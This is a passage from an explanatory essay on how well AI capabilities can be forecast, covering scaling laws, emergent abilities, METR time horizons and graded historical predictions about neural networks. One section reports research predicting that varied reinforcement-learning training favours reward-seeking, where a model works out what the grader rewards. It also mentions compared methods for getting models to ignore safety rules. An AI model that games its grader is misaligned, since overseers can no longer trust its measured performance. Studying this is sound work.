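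Developers now also spend a great deal of computing power on reinforcement learning, which the old formulas did not cover. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to the pass rate during this training. They used the first 50,000 hours of processor time in one run to predict the next 50,000, and the prediction held. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen and colleagues found that the most important part of the change in a model's parameters follows an almost straight line. By extending that line from early in a run, they could finish training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. Both methods are useful to engineers, but they need data from a run that has already started. Doubling the length of a run is also a much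 smaller extrapolation than OpenAI's factor of 10,000.

### Why the average hides the tasks

Even an almost perfect forecast of a model's loss can be of very little use for predicting its performance on any one task. Suppose that one token in 10,000 in a large body of text is the answer to a calculation. An old model gives these tokens a probability of 10% and is useless at the calculation, while a new model gives them 90% and is fairly good at it. The loss on each of these tokens falls by 2.2, but the average over the whole text falls by only 0.00022, which is too little for an engineer to notice on a scaling curve.

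Averages over tasks have the same weakness. Under OpenAI's formula for HumanEval, a model that solves each of two problems half the time gets almost the same score as one that solves the first 90% of the time and the second 28%. Someone who needs a solution to the second problem couldn't tell from a predicted score which of these models to expect.

### Emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems, but scores rose steeply from that size onward.

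Another of their examples shows that arguments based on a model's design can mislead. In the Word in Context test, the model must say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause, since it read text in only one direction. Google's PaLM, which also read text in one direction but was about three times as large, later did better than chance.

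Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the abruptness often comes from the measure. Suppose that a task has ten steps, that a model gets each one right with probability p, and that it gets credit only if all ten are right. If the steps are independent, it succeeds with probability p^10:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
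|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If errors are independent, the chance of getting a whole answer right is the accuracy on each token raised to the power of the answer's length. When a test gives credit only for fully correct long answers, a model whose accuracy per token rises from 0.50 to 0.70 therefore seems to have learned nothing, while one that rises from 0.80 to 0.95 seems to have made a breakthrough. LeCun used the same formula to argue that long answers must fail, but it also shows how quickly they improve once errors become rare.

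Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size when they counted the wrong digits in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong. With a larger set of test questions, they also found that the smaller models got some answers completely right. In a large public collection of tasks, over 92% of the apparently emergent abilities occurred under two measures, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability. They also made abilities in simple image-recognition networks look emergent by choosing a harsh enough measure.

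This explains much of the abruptness, but it helps forecasters less than one might expect. People who use a model to add up invoices need the right total, and a nearly right one is useless to them. To forecast when a model will produce the right total, one must know how many steps the task has and predict p quite precisely. If the forecast for p is 0.93, give or take 0.02, the chance of success on ten steps is between 39% and 60%. For a job such as running a shop, nobody knows what the steps are.

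Using a continuous measure does not remove all the abruptness. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which, even with such a measure, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller size, and used the results to estimate where it would appear without that training. In some cases they could predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability, a much shorter range than that of OpenAI's forecast of the loss.

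Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict, even though each question needs only one step. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) traced how these scores are calculated from the model's probabilities. The tester takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave the right option, converts it to a probability, compares it with the probabilities of the wrong options, and records only whether the right option ranked highest. Across five families of models and twelve tests, each step weakened the correlation between the score and the size of the training run.

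Much of the difficulty in predicting multiple-choice scores comes from the comparison with the wrong options. Suppose that a small model gives the right option a probability of 5% and the best wrong option 3%, with most of the rest going to words that are not options at all. A larger model has learned what an answer should look like, and gives them 20% and 25%. Its loss on the right option has fallen from 3.0 to 1.6, as a scaling law might predict, but its answer has changed from right to wrong. Forecasting the score therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of particular wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues think that scaling laws for these probabilities may be possible.

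*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta worked around the problem for its largest Llama 3 model. The company first predicted the model's loss on the right answers to a set of school science questions, then converted that loss into a score using a curve fitted to existing models. The prediction extrapolated across a factor of about 10,000 in computing power and was only slightly too low. But Meta fitted the curve partly to larger, older models that could already answer many of the questions. Forecasters cannot fit such a curve for a capability that no model has yet.

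### What mechanistic understanding has foreseen

If researchers knew which internal process produces a capability, they might be able to say when a model will acquire it. The best-known attempt is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text, such as a few worked examples, to predict what comes later. Olsson and colleagues traced much of this ability to "induction heads", parts of the attention step that continue repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared before and the text now reads "Mrs", an induction head raises the probability of "Dalloway". This normally takes two layers. Attention in the earlier layer adds to each token a record of the one before it, so "Dalloway" is marked as following "Mrs". The later layer looks for a token whose record matches the current word,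 and copies that token.

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed suddenly, early in training, and that in-context learning improved sharply at the same time. Models with only one layer showed neither change. The researchers then changed the design so that a single layer could combine each token with the previous one. If their explanation was right, a one-layer model should now show the same sudden improvement, and it did.

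That experiment is good evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism, at least in small models; for large models, they had mostly correlations. They did not foresee the capability, however. OpenAI had demonstrated in-context learning with GPT-3 two years earlier, and people looked for its cause because it was already famous.

Neel Nanda and colleagues came closer to an early warning with their tiny network for clock arithmetic. Once they knew that it added numbers as rotations, they could measure how much of its output came from rotations at each point in training. They found that this general method had started to form after about 1,400 passes through the data and had grown steadily for some 8,000 more. The network's answers to unfamiliar sums improved sharply only afterwards, as it shed what it had memorised. The switch from memorised sums to the general method therefore looked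 sudden when judged by the answers alone.

Someone with this measure could have predicted the improvement thousands of passes ahead. But Nanda and colleagues built the measure by reverse-engineering a trained network, so they had to know the solution before they could watch it form. The same approach might work for a second network that learns the same task. It is unclear how it would work for a capability no one has seen, in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

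*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) starts from mathematics rather than from a finished network. It extends a theory of learning to reinforcement learning, and predicts that training should move from simple strategies that earn poor rewards to complex strategies that earn good ones. In an experiment with a small grid-shaped world, this happened in sudden steps, with rewards improving as the measured complexity of the strategy rose. The theory predicted the order in which a program would learn strategies, but not what a language model would be able to do after training.

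Other researchers try to predict which habits reinforcement learning will spread. A habit should become more common if attempts that include it succeed more often than those that don't. Suppose a model checks its work in 10% of its attempts, and these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. Checking then occurs in 11.8% of the successful attempts. If each round of training raised the model's rate of checking to the rate among its successful attempts, checking would become a little more common every round.

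Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) turns reasoning of this kind into a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research report that measurements on several reinforcement-learning set-ups support the framework. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and does that.

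Varied training tasks may favour reward-seeking. If developers spread training over a hundred kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them helps in a hundredth of the attempts, while guessing what the grader will reward helps every time. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model in which enough task variety could make reward-seeking dominant by the end, however rare it was at the start.

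This counts as a forecast because developers can test it by varying their training and seeing whether reward-seeking increases. It concerns a model's habits more than its capabilities, and it predicts the direction of a change but not its date. It also assumes that the trait already occurs occasionally, much as OpenAI's HumanEval forecast required the small models to solve each problem at least once. None of these studies of mechanisms and training identified a new capability of large language models before a model had it.

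### A trend without a mechanism

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, forecasts from an observed trend rather than one derived from how models work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR's staff timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then gave the tasks to AI systems. For each system, they fitted a curve linking its chance of success to the time a person needs. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it has a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the system usually works through several times faster.

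METR's original curve, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it, is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the system's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, α reflects how capable the system is, and β sets how fast its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. If β were 0.6, a system with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed on eight-hour tasks about 23% of the time, and its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

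The estimated horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Early in 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which reports on METR's November update, gives a doubling time of four months.

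The models' horizons are estimated without using their release dates, so Nguyen and Fithian call the exponential growth "entirely empirical". A forecaster just extends the trend line, and simple rules of this sort have beaten human forecasters.

GPT-5 allows a small comparison between extrapolating a trend and forecasting from causes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls fairly convincing arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast because companies were greatly increasing their reinforcement learning, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. In March, METR had put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, at about 50 minutes. Extending the trend from that release to August gives about 1 hour 25 minutes if horizons double every seven months, and 2 hours 10 minutes if they double every four. The four-month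 trend almost exactly matched GPT-5's horizon, while the eight-hour forecast was more than three times too high.

The trend also led people to underestimate progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The leader at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, was at about five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she concluded that her forecast was much too low. Such forecasts depend heavily on which part of the curve is extended. Thirteen months of growth from five hours gives 18 hours at the long-run rate and 48 at the faster recent rate, and the curve does not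 show which rate will continue.

One could try to settle this by thinking about causes. The essay *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth sped up because companies were rapidly moving their spending into reinforcement learning, and that it will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a large share. This is a sensible use of knowledge about how developers make models, but the same kind of argument overshot in 2025, and the period this forecast covers is not over.

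The rate at which time horizons are growing is better established than the horizon of any single model. Cotra notes that the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to test it. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had shortened recent horizons by up to 20%, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

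Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR released its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The models did less well on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful.

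The critic Ramez Naam thinks people read far too much into the trend. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons, at 80% success, with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference may come from the extrapolation, since Naam did not use horizons that METR had measured directly. But METR itself expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and says its tasks are much tidier than real jobs. A gap of this size is a good reason not to apply the trend to a whole occupation, though it does not show that the trend is wrong for the tasks METR measures.

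Even on those tasks, the horizon is an average. METR reports that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The trend had predicted GPT-5's horizon quite well, but it could not have been used to predict which tasks the model would always complete and which it would always fail.

### Can researchers guess which method will work?

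These forecasts all concern models built with known methods, but progress also depends on new ones. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether specialists can predict which new methods will work. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and asked which had done better on most of the tests in the paper. Guessing would be right half the time.

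Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies language models, voted in groups of five, with one group for each of five topics. Most had published on their topic. Across 45 pairs, the group's majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. The researchers also didn't agree with each other much. On average, they sided with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

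Wen and colleagues also picked out the most accurate researcher on each topic, and these five together scored 60.0%. That figure probably overstates the five researchers' skill, because Wen and colleagues chose them by their results on the same questions, and in any large enough group someone will do well by chance.

Their own system did better. It searched earlier papers for relevant results and passed them to a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 older pairs. Each test pair included at least one method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

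| Forecaster | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five researchers | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best researcher on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 45 | 64.4% |
| Trained system | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| Trained system, unpublished methods | 33 | 63.6% |

The 45 pairs are too few for a precise comparison. The system got 29 right and the researchers 22, and someone guessing at random could easily get anywhere from 16 to 29. The result on 1,585 pairs is much more precise, but no people attempted those. The test on unpublished methods best guards against the system having had access to the answers, but it is also small, with 21 correct out of 33.

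The system succeeded because it was trained on past results. Without that training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and stronger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 did about the same or slightly better. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, it scored only 48%. They suspect that the reasoning it learned from was poor, since it came from a model that could barely do the task. A later paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), also found that small models with this kind of training can match or beat much larger ones without it.

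The researchers were often misled by mathematically complex methods that performed worse. They had about nine minutes for each pair of methods and could not test anything. In their own laboratories they would normally run a small experiment first, and much of their practical skill lies in choosing and interpreting such experiments. Without one, their knowledge of the field did not help them pick the better method.

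## How have confident predictions about neural networks turned out?

The researchers who failed to pick the better of two methods were guessing quickly about narrow questions. Scientists have also made much broader predictions in public, often after years of thought, and have given reasons based on how AI systems work. The table lists ten of these predictions. Most of the oldest concern programs that followed hand-written rules, for decades the main rival to neural networks. Several later ones concern deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers.

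| Forecaster | Prediction | Reason | Outcome by late 2026 | What held or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1960 | Within 20 years, machines will be able to do any work a person can | Programs could already solve problems by manipulating symbols | Wrong about the date | Success on puzzles did not carry over to ordinary work |
| Hubert Dreyfus, 1965 | The AI methods of the day will not lead to general intelligence | People do not think by following explicit rules | Right about those methods | The limits applied to hand-written rules, not to all computers |
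| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation, machines will master almost every kind of intellectual work | Programs could already play games and do some mathematics | Wrong about the date | Early successes did not extend to harder problems |
| Minsky and Seymour Papert, 1969 | More complex neural networks will probably disappoint too | Proofs about the simplest networks | Wrong | The proofs held, but did not cover deeper networks |
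| Douglas Hofstadter, 1979 | A program that can beat anyone at chess will need general intelligence | Chess draws on the whole of human thought | Wrong since 1997 | Fast search was enough for chess |
| Hans Moravec, 1998 | Cheap computers will match the brain's power in the 2020s, and AI will keep pace | AI had improved about as fast as its hardware | Largely right so far | Progress did follow computing power |
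| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Within five years, deep learning will do better than radiologists | Deep learning is well suited to reading images | Wrong about the date | Networks learned to read some scans, and reading scans is only part of the job |
| Andrew Ng, 2016 | AI can probably automate mental tasks that take a person under a second | Networks learn to match inputs to outputs from many examples | Right about many tasks | Examples covered common cases better than rare ones |
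| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | No language model will learn from text that pushing a table moves the things on it | No text explains this | Wrong | Text contained the information indirectly |
| Gary Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning may be near the limits of scale, and trustworthy AI will also need symbols | Larger models had improved little in reasoning and truthfulness | Wrong about reasoning, partly right about reliability | The weaknesses were real, but several shrank |

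### The first forecasts and their critics

Optimism about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, according to Muehlhauser (2016), whose research for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy traced many early forecasts to their original sources. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994.

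This optimism came partly from a belief, held by many of the first AI researchers, that a few general principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour and that they could find these principles by studying chess. As chess programs improved, they thought general intelligence was close. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, one of the best-known sceptics, also linked chess to general intelligence. He predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and he thought such programs were far off because general intelligence was. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching about 200 million positions a second.

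Hofstadter doubted neural networks for much longer. In 2022 he published absurd questions that GPT-3 had answered as if they made sense, such as when Egypt was carried across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. In an interview a year later, after GPT-4's release, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon surpass people. He had not expected anything like thought from a network in which signals only flow forward. He deserves credit for changing his mind in public, but he could not explain how the models worked any better than before, so his new forecast does not deserve much more weight than his old one.

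The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known critic of the early optimists. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the research institute RAND, he argued that people rely on intuition and a feeling for context that programmers could not write down as rules. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor, but concluded that it was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Its main fault was loose wording. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time. Language models also run on digital computers, but they learn from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. If Dreyfus was right that people cannot spell out what they know, that may help explain why learning from examples worked better.

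Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, came closer than any of them to describing what would eventually work. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which single components had no easily described function and only groups of them did. This is a fairly good description of a neural network, whose individual components interpretability researchers have found hard to explain. He was wrong that these tasks might require a new type of computer, since an ordinary one can simulate a neural network if it is fast enough. In 1963 he added that he expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two.

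### What "Perceptrons" proved

A perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold. Suppose that a perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, it must satisfy four conditions:

0 ≤ t (both inputs are 0, so the output is 0)

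w₁ > t and w₂ > t (one input is 1, so the output is 1)

w₁ + w₂ ≤ t (both inputs are 1, so the output is 0)

The middle conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is more than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is also more than t. This contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training can teach a perceptron this task.

An extra layer solves the problem. One unit outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, a second outputs 1 if both are, and a third outputs 1 if the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

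In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved results about the limits of simple neural networks and doubted that more complex ones would do much better. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls these doubts unduly pessimistic in hindsight. A standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes says *Perceptrons* soon caused funding for neural networks to fall to almost nothing.

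The theorems are still true, but they did not cover networks with more layers, and it was a mistake to apply them there. It is less clear how much harm the book did. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, gwern argues that someone else would have pointed out the problems with perceptrons if Minsky had not, and that computers were far too slow for deeper networks anyway.

### Radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because it was well suited to reading scans.

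Ten years after Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists, the United States has more of them but still has too few. The American College of Radiology reports that their number rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, cites an economist's estimate of about 10% growth over the last ten years. He also reports 7,469 job advertisements in May 2026 and average pay of $571,000 in 2025. The technologists who operate the scanners are also scarce. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, estimates that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than expected for its size.

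Following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have been harmful. According to the American College of Radiology, the share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. If 2% left every year and nobody replaced them, the number of radiologists would fall by about 18% in ten years.

In May 2025 Hinton admitted that he had spoken too broadly, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even this narrower forecast was too early. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that in 2017 a network called CheXNet could already detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models look for a single condition in one type of scan, so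 a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Their accuracy can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals.

General-purpose models do not have to specialise in this way, but they have done much worse. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compared them with people on difficult cases. On cases involving the chest, the digestive system and the urinary and reproductive system, radiologists were right 80% to 84% of the time and trainees about 55%. The best models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 28% and 32%. In the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), no general-purpose model passed any of the mock papers for a British radiology exam. That report comes from a company that developed a specialised model and has an interest in this result. General-purpose models have also improved since both tests.

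Hinton's advice also depended on things outside his field. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in 2012 that found radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. One of Mousa's readers objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little besides interpret images. But legal and financial obstacles apply to them too. Many insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has checked, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

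Reading scans faster may also increase demand for them. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity on CT scans rose 98% within a year. Hospitals that went digital did not lay off radiologists, because doctors ordered more scans. In the United States, the number of scans per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008.

The history of medical software gave good reason for caution in 2016. After promising trials, US clinics were using computers to help read about 74% of mammograms by 2010. Yet a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer.

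### One second of thought

In a 2016 article from Harvard Business School Publishing, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. He reasoned that a network can learn to turn an input into a response if it has enough examples, such as tens of thousands of photographs labeled by whether they contain people.

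In Nautilus in 2018, Marcus called Ng's claim about automating mental tasks overselling. He quoted Ng as saying "any mental task", but Ng had written "a mental task" and included the word "probably". The difference matters because a rule qualified by "probably" and "near future" can have many exceptions without being false.

Ng was right about tagging photographs and recognising speech, but less right about rare situations. One of his examples of a suitable task was deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. In 2022 Marcus described a Tesla in self-driving mode that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road, whom a human driver can recognise at a glance. The training data presumably contained few such scenes.

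Ng did not say that AI couldn't do longer tasks, but anyone who took his rule as a limit would have been badly wrong, since GPT-5 has a two-hour time horizon.

### Was deep learning hitting a wall?

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in March 2022, Marcus argued that scaling had made models more fluent but not more trustworthy. He pointed out that scaling laws are only observed regularities, which may stop holding, and that they measure how well models predict words, not how well they comprehend them. He cited research showing that scale helped less with reasoning, common sense and truthfulness than with other things. He wanted hybrid systems that combine deep learning with symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to variables, as in algebra. He also described a contest in the dungeon game NetHack in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning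 entries by three to one.

Two years later, Marcus reviewed about twenty of his claims in *Deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* and marked none wrong. He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress", but said his earlier article had been about obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling would not be enough to overcome them. He described it the same way in an interview with *Communications of the ACM*.

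The article supports this defence only in part. Marcus did ask what it would take to build AI that people can trust, and he hedged his claim about scale, writing that the field "may already be running into scaling limits". But he mentioned general intelligence only twice, near the end, where he argued for hybrids. Much of the article was about the models of the day and their likely successors. He wrote that scaling was starting to falter on reasoning and common sense, and that deep learning alone still struggled with arithmetic. A reader in 2022 would reasonably have expected larger models to improve little in these areas.

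Neural networks have improved a great deal since Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in 2022. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without a separate symbolic system. Marcus could answer that he had said only that scale would not be enough, and that developers achieved this with reinforcement learning as well as scale. This is a fair defence of what he said about scale, but not of his title, since a language model trained by reinforcement learning is still deep learning.

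Marcus's case for hybrids is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as one. Many AI systems now run code and search databases, and in 2024 Marcus said that looking up documents was the kind of symbolic technique he had recommended. He was right if any neural network that can use a calculator is a hybrid, but a definition that broad would have made his prediction very unlikely to fail.

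He was right about two practical problems, the first of which was fabrication. He cited output from a new OpenAI system stating that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain recover from meditation. OpenAI acknowledged in September 2025 that GPT-5 still produced fabrications, though less often than earlier models.

The other was driverless cars, which he warned might need more than scale to become safe. They arrived much later than many in the industry had promised. But he overstated the delay in 2024 when he wrote that there was still no commercial rollout. Waymo had been selling driverless rides to the public in Phoenix since 2020, and by the spring of 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in a few cities. Waymo's cars use detailed maps and several kinds of sensor as well as neural networks, so they do not show that scale alone was enough.

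### What text can teach

In an interview in January 2022, Yann LeCun said he thought no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", could ever learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explains this, because everyone knows it. Within about a year, language models were answering questions of this kind correctly.

LeCun was probably right that few people have written down that an object on a table moves when the table does. But people write about spilling coffee when someone bumps a table, and about moving a desk with the lamp still on it. A model trained to predict many such passages can learn the general rule. Marcus had made a similar mistake in 2018, when he wrote that deep learning had no obvious way to incorporate basic facts, such as the fact that dogs have noses. Both men knew how the networks learned, but they misjudged what was in the data.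 Still, answering a question about a moving table in words is much easier than clearing a table with a robot arm, and LeCun's example doesn't show whether text is enough for that.

His broader claim is that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes one of his arguments, that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through sight as the largest language model has through text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, the total is about 10¹⁴ bytes. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens, at three or four bytes each, also takes in about 10¹⁴ bytes.

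The comparison suggests that text is a small part of what people learn from, but it does not show that text is too little, because a byte of text and a byte of vision are not equally informative. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes and learns almost nothing, while the same amount of text would fill more than a hundred long books.

LeCun has kept to this view. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him saying in 2025 that scaling up language models is "just not going to" produce human-level AI, and in April 2026 Brown University reported that he still wanted a new approach. Nobody can yet judge whether he is right, because there is no agreed test for human-level intelligence. The leading developers also no longer train on text alone, so they could reach that level without proving him wrong.

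### Why scale surprised so many specialists

A few people did expect scale to matter a great deal. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1998 that AI programs had improved about as fast as the computers they ran on. He estimated that matching the human brain would take about 100 trillion operations a second, and predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s. The best gaming graphics cards now do. He could not say which method would use that power, and training the largest AI models takes many thousands of more powerful chips. But he was right on the main point, that progress would depend on computing power.

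In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first well-known scaling laws for language models, which quantified how a model's average prediction error falls as model size, training data and computing power increase. A much bolder prediction was that useful abilities would appear as this error fell, and many did.

Most specialists were less impressed by scale, even though they knew far more about neural networks than the public. The pseudonymous writer gwern, who by 2019 saw a real possibility that deep learning would keep scaling to human-level abilities, offers an explanation. When computers are slow and data is scarce, researchers can easily improve a program by building in their own knowledge. A general method does worst at this stage because it has to learn everything from the data.

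Spelling correction is a simple example that Marcus himself describes. With little data, a programmer does best by writing rules, for instance that people often swap adjacent letters. A search engine with billions of queries can use its users' own corrections and needs no spelling rules.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule-based program can never get its error rate below 25%, because the rules leave things out. A general method starts at 80%, but its error halves with every thousandfold increase in computing power:

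| Computing power | Error of rule-based program | Error of general method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% |
| 100 | 31% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% | 20% |
| 100,000,000 | 25% | 13% |

A researcher who has only enough computing power for the first three rows will see the general method lose every time. An experienced researcher has seen it lose more often than a beginner has, and may be more confident that it doesn't work. The NetHack contest that impressed Marcus also compared the approaches at only one level of computing power, so it could not show which would win with a thousand times as much.

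In the invented example, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 5 over the first three rows, so someone who plotted both curves could have predicted the reversal. But gwern, who likes to forecast from trends, cannot remember seeing any such graph for neural networks. By his account, researchers needed many failed experiments to find the right techniques, but nobody would pay to run them on a supercomputer because neural networks had a record of failure. Researchers found the techniques only when computing was so cheap that people with almost no funding could run the experiments. By then there was a lot of unused computing power, and progress looked sudden.

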